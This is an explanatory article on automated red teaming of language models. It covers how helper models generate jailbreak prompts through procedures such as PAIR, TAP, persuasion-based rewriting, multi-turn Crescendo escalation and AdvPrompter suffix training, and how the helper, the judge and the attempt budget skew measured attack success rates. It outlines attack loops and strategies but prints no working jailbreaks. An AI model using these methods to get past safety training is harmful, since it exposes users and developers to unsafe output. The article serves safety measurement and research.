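# Using language models to write jailbreak prompts, and how the helper model distorts measurements of the target

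## What it means to test one language model with another

Automated red teaming is a way to test the safety of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In one widespread form, a second language model writes prompts intended to make the first one break its rules, and a person or a program then decides whether it did. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and researchers run them to compare models and defences. The result is usually a single percentage, the attack success rate. It depends on the model that wrote the prompts as well as the model under test, although people tend to read it as a property of the tested model alone.

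### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Developers therefore then give it safety training, which uses examples and feedback to teach the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. This training usually works. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a recent model, refused or steered away from 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and answered 87.7% of clearly harmless ones. A developer has to watch both numbers, because a model that refused every request would be safe but useless.

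A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer its training should have prevented. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, defines the attack as taking a prompt that asks for something the model has learned to avoid and submitting a modified version in the hope of getting an on-topic answer.

Developers look for jailbreaks before release because the public will look for them afterwards. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company took down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Developers can also use the jailbreaks they find to fix the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the basic defence, adversarial training, as a loop in which the developer searches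 for inputs that break the model and then trains the model on them.

Training a model to resist one attack can protect it less well against others. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a small model against an attack that uses gradient search, a mathematical procedure for adjusting a prompt piece by piece, and reduced that attack's success rate to 5.9%. The training helped less against dissimilar attacks, including some in which a language model writes the prompts. Most of the difficulty in measuring robustness arises because a model can resist one attacker but not another.

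### Helper, target and judge

The target is the model whose vulnerability the testers want to measure. The helper is the language model that writes the adversarial prompts; papers also call it the attacker, the red-team model or the auxiliary model. The judge decides from the target's answer whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

Suppose a developer has trained the target never to give out a recipe for leek soup, a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. The testers tell the helper to obtain the recipe and give it some standing instructions. The helper writes a first prompt, perhaps one that sets the request inside a story. The target refuses, and the judge reads the exchange and returns a score of 0. A program passes the prompt, the reply and the score back to the helper, which uses them to write a second prompt. This time the target answers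 with quantities and a cooking time. The judge returns 1, and the program records the jailbreak as successful. If every attempt had failed, the program would have stopped at a preset limit and recorded the jailbreak as unsuccessful.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an attack that follows this basic loop. In PAIR, the helper keeps the whole history of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt without that history. One model can also fill two roles. Perez and colleagues built both their helper and their target chatbot on the same model, Gopher. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used the helper model as the judge during the attack and a separate classifier to count the successes afterwards.

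*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), adopts a formal definition in which the judge compares the target's answer with the original request. The judge is not given the rewritten prompt, which may hide what the attacker wanted. Judges still make mistakes. Chao and colleagues checked six automatic judges against the majority vote of three human experts on 100 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Llama Guard, the judge they chose for their experiments, agreed 76% of the time. It wrongly reported a jailbreak in 7% of the harmless cases and missed 47% of the real ones. They accepted the misses because they thought it worse to count benign behaviour as a jailbreak.

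The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored whether the answers were specific and convincing gave it 2.7%. On one target, many of the supposed successes were just translations of the request back into English. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and compared eight judges on identical outputs, found one comparison in which the judge and its cut-off changed which model appeared more robust. A better judge would remove this error but not the helper's influence.

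### Success rates, HarmBench and MMLU-Pro

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that an attack succeeded. If the testers try 100 requests and the target gives way on 30, the ASR is 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when the figure is usually a share of goals. An attacker may make many attempts at one goal, and a study has to decide how to count them. The common answer is ASR@k, under which a request counts as broken if any of k attempts succeeds:

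ASR@k = (requests with at least one success in k attempts) ÷ (all requests)

Panfilov and colleagues, for example, report ASR@25.

Raising k, the number of attempts allowed per request, makes success more likely even if the target and helper stay the same. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p is 1% and the chance of success over 90 attempts is about 60%. The formula is only a guide for a helper that learns from its failures, because its attempts are not independent, but the effect also appears in practice. Nguyen and colleagues gave an older model, Llama 2, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. Their language-model judge counted no successes when they sampled one answer per request, but counted success on half of the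 requests when they sampled 100, although some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic.

Whether a report counts attempts or scenarios can change the success rate just as much. Reflection AI commissioned Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, to attack Beam with a helper called Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The biological-weapons part had 50 scenarios. In a hypothetical case where Shade used every attempt and broke 25 of those scenarios exactly once each, it would have succeeded in 0.25% of attempts and broken 50% of scenarios.

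Comparing such rates requires at least a common list of requests, and HarmBench is a widely used one. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving an image, across seven subject areas that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. HarmBench also prescribes a procedure in which the attack method produces test prompts for each behaviour, the target answers them, and a classifier marks each answer. An answer counts as a success if it is a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour, even a poor one, so that a model is not rated safe just because it lacks skill. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the length of the answers because they found that this setting alone could change the measured rate by up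 to 30%.

HarmBench does not fix the attack method, since one of its purposes is to compare attack methods. Mazeika and colleagues write the success rate as ASR(y, g, f), a function of the behaviour y, the attack method g and the target f. When a language model writes the prompts, that model is part of g. Two studies can therefore use the same behaviours, classifier and target and still measure different things because their helper models differ.

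*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's general ability, whether the model serves as helper or target, and contains no harmful requests. It has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, from mathematics and physics to law and psychology. Most questions have ten possible answers, which makes a lucky guess unlikely, and many require several steps of reasoning. In the first tests, scores ranged from 15.9% for Gemma-2B, a very small model, to 72.6% for GPT-4o. Panfilov and colleagues use such scores to calculate the capability gap, the difference in general ability between helper and target. An MMLU-Pro score is only a stand-in for skill at writing jailbreaks, because the test doesn't require a model to persuade or mislead anyone.

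### Why testers use a helper

Developers still employ people to write jailbreaks, but their time is expensive, which limits the number and variety of prompts they write. Perez and colleagues had their helper write half a million questions for a chatbot. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that came to more than 18,000 failures that nobody had to find by hand. Chao and colleagues put the cost of a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna, a small open model, at less than three cents.

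Gradient search is also automatic, but it has two drawbacks that a helper avoids. It tends to produce strings of characters that no ordinary user would type, whereas a helper writes sentences that a tester can read and learn from. It also needs the target's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which the companies behind many leading models keep secret. A helper only needs to send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. Chao and colleagues could therefore run PAIR against all seven of their targets, including five closed models, but could run the gradient attack they used for comparison on only two. PAIR also sent far fewer prompts, at most 90 per request compared with about 256,000 for the gradient attack.

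Unlike a fixed list of prompts, a helper can also respond to what the target does. Reflection AI tested 13 models on harmful tasks in which the model operates software tools. In one version, each model continued a prewritten sequence of actions, and eight of the 13 never complied. In the other, a language model played a malicious user and adjusted its requests as the conversation went on, and the same eight models complied in 4.4% to 37.0% of cases. The two versions also used different scoring, so the adaptive user may not account for the whole increase, but the fixed version showed no difference among these eight models.

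### One target, two success rates

Suppose a laboratory tests the same target twice, using the same 100 harmful requests, judge and number of attempts. The attack success rate is 10% with helper A and 40% with helper B. The target has the same weaknesses in both tests, but the laboratory would have described it as fairly robust if it had used only helper A, and as weak if it had used only helper B.

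The gap could have several causes. Helper A may have had safety training and refused to write prompts for 70 of the requests. In that case, the target was attacked on only 30 requests and complied with 10, a third, which is not far from helper B's result. Helper A may instead have written a prompt every time, but written them badly. Or its prompts may have been competent but all of one kind, which the target happened to have been trained against. This last possibility is a problem of coverage, meaning that the helper is likely to write only some of the prompts that would break the target. Perez and colleagues list coverage among the limitations of their method, because a language model learns biases from its training text and writes about some topics more than others.

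Statisticians call such an influence a confounder, meaning something other than the quantity being measured that changes the result and can be mistaken for it. If one school sets its pupils an easy exam and another sets a hard one, the difference in marks may come from the exams, and the marks alone are not enough to tell. Panfilov and colleagues call a helper's refusal a confounder. Models with safety training typically decline to take part in red teaming, so the researchers modified each helper to make it cooperate before comparing them. This let them compare the helpers' skill rather than their willingness.

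A low success rate can therefore mean that the target is robust or that the helper writes poor jailbreak prompts, and the rate alone does not show which. A high rate is less ambiguous. If the judge was right, the target did comply with those requests, and any weakness in the helper can only have hidden more failures.

### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

How much the helper matters depends on what the testers want to know. Red teaming began largely as a search for examples, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use as a kind of "existence proof". If the target gives out a forbidden recipe, that shows the weakness exists, whether the prompt came from a brilliant helper, a mediocre one, or an accident. The developer can look at the prompt and start on a repair. The testers only need to confirm that the judge was right and the output really is a recipe.

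One successful attack cannot show how often the target fails. As Nguyen and colleagues note, it does not establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort the attack takes. The measured failure rate depends on which prompts the target received, and the helper chose those prompts.

The ranking of targets also depends on the helper, even when every target faces the same one. In the invented example, the first target scores 10% with helper A and 40% with helper B. If a second target scores 20% with A and 25% with B, the first looks safer when tested with A, but the second looks safer when tested with B. Using one helper throughout removes a difference between the tests, but that helper may still work better against one target than another.

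A claim of safety is the most open to error, because it rests on attacks that did not work. Perez and colleagues write that if no test prompt draws out harmful behaviour, the testers have evidence that the risk is low on the kinds of prompts they tested. Reflection AI attaches the same condition to a related test of Beam and other models, which used one fixed message hidden in e-mails and other documents to try to redirect the model. Several models scored 0.0%, meaning that no attack succeeded in those trials, though a different attack might.

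## How helper models write adversarial prompts

A helper works inside an attack procedure, a fixed program that gives it instructions, controls what it sees of earlier attempts and selects which of its prompts to send to the target. Researchers have built many such procedures since 2022. Some need a helper that can work out from a refusal what to change, while others only need one that can rewrite a sentence in a given style. A helper can therefore do well in one procedure and badly in another, even against the same target.

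### Sampling questions and training on the failures

In early work by Perez and colleagues, the helper writes a large set of questions, the target answers them, and a classifier estimates how likely each reply is to be offensive. The simplest version, zero-shot generation, gives the helper no examples and no hint that anyone wants to provoke the target. The helper was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that had only learned to continue text. The researchers gave it the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, let it continue the list, and repeated this until they had half a million questions. Most were harmless conversation openers. About 2.3% were offensive in themselves, compared with 36% of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

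The other three versions use the questions that worked to find more of them. In stochastic few-shot generation, the program shows the helper five earlier questions as examples. It picks them at random but strongly favours those that drew offensive replies. If r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, the chance of picking a question is proportional to

e^(r / 0.1)

so a question with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to serve as an example as one with r = 0.1. In the supervised version, the researchers fine-tuned the helper, meaning that they trained it further, on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They went through these questions only once, so that the helper would keep some variety.

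The last version uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The helper writes a question x, the target replies with y, and the reward rises with the classifier's score r(x, y). The objective is to maximise the expected harm,

E[r(x, y)], where x is a question from the helper,

which is the average score over the questions the helper tends to write. On its own, this objective would let the helper ask its single best question for ever. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the supervised helper, which was their starting point. The training minimises

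α × (distance from the supervised helper) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With α = 0.3, the weakest penalty they tested, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, although most of them were variations on one theme. The rate with zero-shot generation was 3.7%, and since the target and the classifier were the same, the more than tenfold increase came from the helper's training. With α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of the human adversaries.

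All four versions assume that questions similar to those the helper already writes will expose the target's failures. The few-shot examples, the fine-tuning data and the starting point for reinforcement learning all come from the first half-million questions, so a kind of question that the helper almost never writes is unlikely to appear later. This is partly why Perez and colleagues sampled so many. A tester who suspects a gap in the questions can also write a new opening for the helper to continue, which typically took the researchers only a few minutes.

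### PAIR: revising a prompt after each refusal

In PAIR, a procedure by Chao and colleagues, the helper works on one harmful request at a time and is given the exact goal. As in the leek-soup example, it revises its prompt after each refusal, with the earlier prompts, answers and scores in view. PAIR also has the helper write a short assessment of how to improve on its earlier attempts before each new prompt.

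At its usual settings, PAIR runs 30 of these loops, called streams, for each request and ends each stream after three prompts. This gives it a target-call budget, the number of times an attack may query the target for one request, of 30 × 3 = 90. The streams do not share their histories, so the helper can learn from at most two failures before starting over, and PAIR depends more on good early prompts than on repeated revision. Chao and colleagues chose this design after running streams for up to 12 steps and finding that successes came most often at the first or second prompt. In streams of more than 50 steps, performance dropped because the helper got stuck repeating itself.

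Many of the helper's jailbreak ideas come from the people who wrote its instructions. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for their PAIR method, based on role-playing, logical appeal and appeal to authority. Each set includes examples and explains why they might work. Of the 88 successful jailbreaks against Vicuna, 82 came from the role-playing instructions. In a separate test on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 93% of requests with its full instructions, 76% without the examples and 87% without the helper's written assessments. The helper's own knowledge of jailbreaks matters less when the instructions supply a strategy, and changing the instructions can change the success rate even with the same helper.

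PAIR's best-known results come from the July 2024 version of the paper. The helper was Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and the requests were the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2, 3% against Claude Instant 1 and 0% against Claude 2. Developers have since replaced all these targets, so the figures are now of historical interest.

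Chao and colleagues attribute the low figures for Llama 2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training. They also suggest that these targets may need different instructions or settings, in which case some of the failures would be due to PAIR. The 0% for Claude 2 is consistent with both explanations.

The procedure depends on a helper that agrees to write jailbreak prompts, follows a strict output format and can infer from a refusal what to try next. When Chao and colleagues tried other helpers against Vicuna, the success rate changed, and they suspected that this was partly due to safety training and formatting errors.

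### TAP: branching and pruning

A PAIR stream cannot return to an earlier prompt after a wrong turn. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single line of attempts with a tree, in a procedure called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The helper writes four new versions of each remaining prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards those that no longer make the original request. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as a jailbreak. If no answer scores 10, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and repeats the process, up to ten times. PAIR is the special case in which the helper writes one version at a time and the program discards nothing.

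A run that never succeeded could send up to 340 prompts at these settings: 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight. Most runs stopped far earlier. Runs averaged 22.5 prompts per request against GPT-4 Turbo and 116.2 against Claude 3 Opus, a harder target.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP with the same helper (Vicuna), the same evaluator (GPT-4) and the same 50 harmful requests from a shortened version of AdvBench, an older test set. The success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was 44% with PAIR and 84% with TAP. On Claude 3 Opus it rose from 24% to 60%, although TAP sent about twice as many prompts there. On Llama 2 it rose only from 0% to 4%. Because the helper was equally skilled in both attacks, the large gains on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus came from a better search over the prompts it wrote.

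Two further tests on GPT-4 Turbo each removed one part of the procedure. Without branching, the success rate was 48%, even though the researchers repeated the whole attack 40 times for each request. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the success rate was 72%, and the average number of prompts rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that the check raises the success rate because the program keeps at most ten prompts after each round, and off-topic prompts can otherwise fill all ten places.

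TAP relies less on the helper than PAIR does, because its evaluator discards prompts that drift from the original request before they reach the target. In PAIR, a helper that often writes such prompts would waste many of the 90 queries. The evaluator in these TAP experiments was GPT-4, a much stronger model than the helper, so the success rate depends on the skill of both models.

The search also assumes that a prompt whose answer scored 4 is a better starting point than one whose answer scored 1. If the target refuses every request outright, every answer may get the lowest score. The program then breaks the ties arbitrarily, and the tree loses its advantage over branching without scores.

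### PAP: rewriting requests with known persuasion techniques

PAIR and TAP leave much of the choice of tactics to the helper. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) chose the tactics in advance. They drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 persuasion techniques in 13 groups, from logical appeal and expert endorsement to threats and false promises. The helper receives a harmful request and the name of one technique, then rewrites the request using that technique. The rewritten request is called a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP), and the attack usually goes by the same name.

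Models with safety training often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so Zeng and colleagues could not rely on an ordinary chatbot as the helper. They instead fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting, using between 100 and 230 examples. PAIR also needs a helper that does not refuse.

In the first of their two experiments, they tried every technique on GPT-3.5 with 42 requests and 20 versions of each prompt, for a total of 33,600 prompts. The target had refused all 42 requests in their plain form. Logical appeal and appeal to authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of request, while threats did poorly. The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical appeal was very effective for requests about practising law without a licence and less so for political campaigning. A helper that knew only one or two techniques would have found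 some subjects much safer than others because of its limited coverage.

PAP's headline figure comes from the second experiment. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the helper again on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the first experiment. For each of 50 harmful requests, the program then tried the techniques one by one, each in a new conversation, until a GPT-4 judge gave an answer the highest of five harmfulness scores. A pass through all 40 techniques counted as one trial, and the program allowed up to ten trials. This meant up to 400 prompts per request, more than four times PAIR's limit. The attack succeeded on 92% of requests with Llama 2, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4.

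With only three trials, PAP's success rates were 68%, 86% and 88% on the same three models, and 0% on both Claude models tested. The other attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried, including PAIR, succeeded on Claude at most 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the Claude models were robust, rather than just a poor match for PAP.

PAP gives the helper no feedback during an attack, not even the target's answers. When a prompt fails, the program simply moves on to the next technique. The helper learned beforehand from prompts that worked on GPT-3.5, so the procedure relies on techniques that persuade people, in wordings that worked on one model, also working on others. They did work on Llama 2 and GPT-4. When they don't work on a new target, a low score may only show that its weaknesses differ from those of GPT-3.5.

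### Crescendo: escalating over several turns

In PAIR, TAP and PAP, the target has no memory of earlier attempts. Crescendo, introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), relies on the target remembering the conversation. It opens with an innocent question near the forbidden topic and moves closer step by step, each time referring to what the target has just written. The researchers first carried out the attack by hand, then automated it with GPT-4 as the helper.

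The automated version gives the helper a description of the strategy, some successful examples, the task, the target's latest answer and a log of all earlier questions with summaries of the answers. The helper writes the next question, and a judge reports how much of the task the latest answer completes. If the target refuses, the program backtracks by deleting the refused question from the target's history, so the target continues as if nobody had asked it. The question stays in the helper's history as a record of what failed. A run lasts at most ten rounds with at most ten rewordings, and the researchers made ten independent runs for each task.

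A small experiment on Llama 2 showed why the order of the questions matters. The attack used three steps to pursue a mild aim, a paragraph containing a swear word. Russinovich and colleagues estimated compliance by measuring how likely the target was to begin its answer with an agreeing word rather than the usual start of a refusal. The second question had a 36.2% chance of compliance on its own and 99.99% after the first. The final request had a 99.9% chance after both questions, but only 17.3% when the researchers left out the first. When the final request named the swear word directly instead of referring back to the target's own text, the chance fell below 1%. This was one example on one model, but it suggests that much of the attack's effect comes from the target's earlier answers.

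Crescendo demands more of its helper than a single-prompt attack does, because the helper has to plan several turns ahead, build on the target's answers, and avoid naming the goal too early. Russinovich and colleagues write that the results depend on the helper's ability and, to a lesser extent, on the judge's, and that safety training can make a helper resist the task. But they used only GPT-4 as the helper, so their results do not show how large either the effect of helper ability or that of safety training is.

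Safety training also caused errors in their judge, GPT-4. It sometimes marked an answer as unsuccessful because the answer broke safety rules, even after judging that it had completed the harmful task. The researchers added a second judge to catch these errors. Left uncorrected, they would have distorted the final count and misled the helper, which reads the judge's verdict before writing the next question.

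Russinovich and colleagues compared attacks on the shortened AdvBench, using GPT-4 as the helper model for every attack that needs one. With GPT-4 also as the target, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs and PAIR in 40.0%, while their ASR@10 was 98% and 76%. On Gemini Pro, Crescendo succeeded in 82.6% of runs and PAIR in 33.0%, with an ASR@10 of 100% and 80%. Crescendo led in every comparison, but its lead on Gemini Pro was less than half as large by ASR@10 as by success rate per run.

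### AdvPrompter: training a helper against one target

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a helper instead of instructing one. They trained it to produce a suffix, a short piece of text that follows the harmful request and makes the target more likely to comply. The helper started as a version of Llama 2 without chat training, which had only learned to continue text.

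A good suffix has a low value of

L = (surprise of the target at a compliant opening) + λ × (surprise of an ordinary language model at the suffix)

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. The first term is small when the target, having read the request and the suffix, is likely to begin with an agreed phrase of compliance. The first words of that phrase count most, because once a model has started to comply it tends to go on. The second term is small when the suffix reads like normal language, and λ sets how much this matters.

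Training alternates between two steps. In the search step, the program builds a suffix one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The helper proposes 48 likely next tokens, and the program queries the target to calculate L for each. To avoid committing too early, the program keeps four promising partial suffixes and extends each one, up to 30 tokens. In the learning step, it fine-tunes the helper on the best suffixes so far, which improves the helper's proposals in the next search. This cycle continues for ten passes through the training requests. For a target with seven billion parameters, training took about 16 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The trained helper could then write a suffix for a new request in one or two seconds without further search.

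The search requires the probabilities that the target assigns to words, which companies often do not reveal for closed models. Paulus and colleagues therefore trained their helpers against open models and tried the resulting prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

With the smaller Vicuna model as the target, the trained helper succeeded on 33.4% of unseen requests in one attempt and on 87.5% in ten. With Llama 2 as the target, it succeeded on only 7.7% in ten attempts. Paulus and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the helper first on suffixes that the search had found against the larger Vicuna model, and trained it against Llama 2 as before. This helper succeeded on 46.1% of the same requests in ten attempts. The target, the judge and the number of attempts were the same, so Llama 2 had seemed robust mostly because the earlier helper had not learned to attack it well.

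This procedure doesn't require the helper model to be willing to write jailbreaks or to know about them beforehand. It does assume that a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer, which is not always true. In one example, the suffix turned a request about bullying people online into one about recognising such bullying, and the target gave a harmless answer. The default judge counted this as a success because it looked for refusal phrases and found none. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered the success rates by 10–15% but did not change the ranking of the attacks. The procedure also assumes that new requests resemble the training requests, and in the experiments both came from the same dataset.

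The training also complicates comparisons between targets, because each target in the study faced a helper trained specifically against it. A low score can mean that the target resists attack or that the helper's training went badly. To tell the two apart, a tester could train several helpers against each target, preferably from different starting points.

### The same procedure under different settings

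The same attack procedure can produce very different success rates against the same model. In three of the papers described above, PAIR attacked the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose weights are public and do not change. Chao and colleagues reported a success rate of 4%, Mehrotra and colleagues 0%, and Zeng and colleagues 30%. The last two used the same 50 requests and had GPT-4 as the judge, but Zeng and colleagues gave the judge a different scale and ran 40 streams instead of PAIR's default of 30. None of the papers varied these settings one at a time, so they do not show which difference mattered most.

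Persuasive rewriting and multi-turn escalation were still in use in 2025 and 2026, often on a smaller scale than in the original studies. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which builds safety benchmarks out of successful attacks, used five of PAP's 40 techniques. It applied each once to 200 requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4 and Mixtral as helpers. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) used only logical appeal, because it had worked best in the original study. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a new helper on rewrites of 520 harmful requests that used the five techniques it had found most effective.

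These attacks are much weaker than using 40 techniques in up to ten trials. The choice of technique also relies on Zeng and colleagues' ranking, which they based on an older target, GPT-3.5. If a newer model is especially resistant to logical appeal, a test that uses only that technique will make the model look safer than it is.

Crescendo is now a standard component of PyRIT, a public red-teaming toolkit. *PsychoPass* (2026) used PyRIT's version with a limit of eight turns and two backtracks per attack, compared with ten rounds and ten rewordings in the original. It counted an attack as successful once the judge's score reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reflection AI's 2026 tests used a closely related design, in which a malicious user adjusted its requests as the conversation went on.

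### What each procedure needs from its helper

The procedures differ most in what they require of the helper, and fluent language comes closest to a requirement they all share. Some defences block text that is unlikely to occur in ordinary writing, and a helper's fluent sentences often get past them. When Chao and colleagues put such a filter in front of Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell only from 88% to 81%, but the same kind of filter reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 from 51% to 17%.

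| Procedure | Willingness to write attacks | Knowledge of strategies | Ability to learn from feedback | Fluent natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sampling | Hardly needed, as the helper only writes ordinary questions | Whatever its training text contained | None | Needed |
| Few-shot, supervised and reinforcement-learned sampling | Replaced by examples or training | Grows out of the questions that worked | Through examples or training, not reasoning | Needed, and a penalty protects it in reinforcement learning |
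| PAIR | Needed for every prompt | Partly supplied, as the instructions describe three strategies | Needed, for up to two revisions per stream | Needed |
| TAP | Needed for every prompt | Partly supplied by the instructions | Needed, with help from the evaluator's selection | Needed |
| PAP | Trained into the helper | Supplied as a list of 40 techniques | None during the attack | Needed |
| Crescendo | Needed at every turn | Supplied as one strategy, which the helper adapts to the task | Needed at every turn | Needed, over a whole conversation |
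| AdvPrompter | Not needed, as the helper has no safety training | Not needed, as the search finds the suffixes | Only during training | Enforced by the objective |

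## Theory: what a success rate obtained through a helper measures

PAIR, TAP, PAP and the other attack procedures search for jailbreaks in different ways, but a little probability theory describes them all. It shows where the helper affects the attack success rate and what a tester must assume to treat that rate as a property of the target.

### The helper as a distribution over prompts

A language model usually gives different answers to the same input, because it picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. One can therefore describe a helper by all the prompts it might write and the probability of each. Chao and colleagues define PAIR in this way, and Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a similar definition for attacks that make many separate attempts. Let q be the harmful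 request, c the history of earlier prompts, answers and scores, x the new prompt and a the target's answer. One attempt then has three steps:

x ~ H(x | q, c), in which the helper writes a prompt

a ~ T(a | x), in which the target answers it

s = J(q, a), in which the judge returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from" and the bar means "given". In Crescendo the target's answer also depends on c, which PAP does not use.

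For an attempt without a history, the chance of success on request q is

p(q) = sum over all prompts x of H(x | q) × v(x, q)

where v(x, q) is the probability that the target answers prompt x in a way that the judge counts as a success. The target's weaknesses affect only v, and the helper's habits affect only H. The test result combines the two.

Suppose the target in the leek-soup example complies with 40% of prompts that set the request inside a story and with no others. Helper A uses a story in 10% of its prompts, and helper B in 80%. Helper A then succeeds in 0.1 × 40% = 4% of attempts and helper B in 0.8 × 40% = 32%, although v is the same for both.

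A full test allows up to k attempts per request and averages the results over a list of requests, so

measured ASR = F(target, helper, attack procedure, budget, judge, requests)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about safety evaluations in general. The observed rate of harm depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (assumptions about who attacks and how) and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

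### A lower bound on what a better attacker could reach

Consider every attack that someone could run against the target with the same access and the same budget. The highest true success rate among them is the target's worst case. The tested attack is one of these attacks, so

true success rate of the tested attack ≤ worst case for that target and budget

If a helper breaks 30 of 100 requests and the judge is right about all 30, a better attacker could do at least as well by copying the helper, so the worst-case success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. This range applies only to the requests tested. If they are a random sample from a larger population, 30 successes are compatible with the helper having a success rate of roughly 21% to 40% in that population.

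The worst-case success rate can be far higher than the measured rate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes attackers who adapted to the design of particular defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the developers had reported rates near zero against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human red-teamers succeeded in every case evaluated, and the researchers concluded that testers cannot yet rely on automated methods alone to expose every vulnerability.

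Lower bounds also cannot rank two targets. If jailbreaks succeed on at least 10% of requests for one target and at least 40% for another, the first may still have the higher worst-case success rate.

When no attack succeeds, the lower bound is zero, which gives no information. The result does support an upper bound, but only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent trials produce no harmful output, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate for such prompts is below 0.57%. This sets no limit on the rate for prompts from another source, because all the harmful answers could come from prompts that this helper almost never writes but another attacker writes often.

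The number of independent trials can also be smaller than the number of prompts. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. By this rule, PAIR's 90 prompts per request count as at most 30 independent trials, one for each stream.

A failed attack is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have broken an unsafe model and probably not a safe one. In an invented example from Kaur, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and even five independent failures divide them by less than eight. An attack with a high success rate can therefore be a poor test of safety. Kaur recommends trying each attack on a positive control,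 a model that testers already know to be vulnerable, and writes that almost no laboratory reports the result.

### How repeated attempts change the rate

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as given earlier, so a small difference in p between two helpers can produce a large difference in measured success rate at some values of k and almost none at others.

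| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 22% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 72% | over 99.9% |

The helper with a 5% chance looks much better than the one with a 1% chance after 25 attempts, but almost the same after 500. Many attempts can therefore make up for a helper that rarely writes a good prompt, but not for one that never does.

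Two helpers with the same average chance of success per attempt can also have different success rates over many attempts. If every request has a 5% chance per attempt, the success rate over 25 attempts is 72%. If one request in ten has a 50% chance and the rest have none, the average chance is still 5%, but the success rate over 25 attempts is about 10%.

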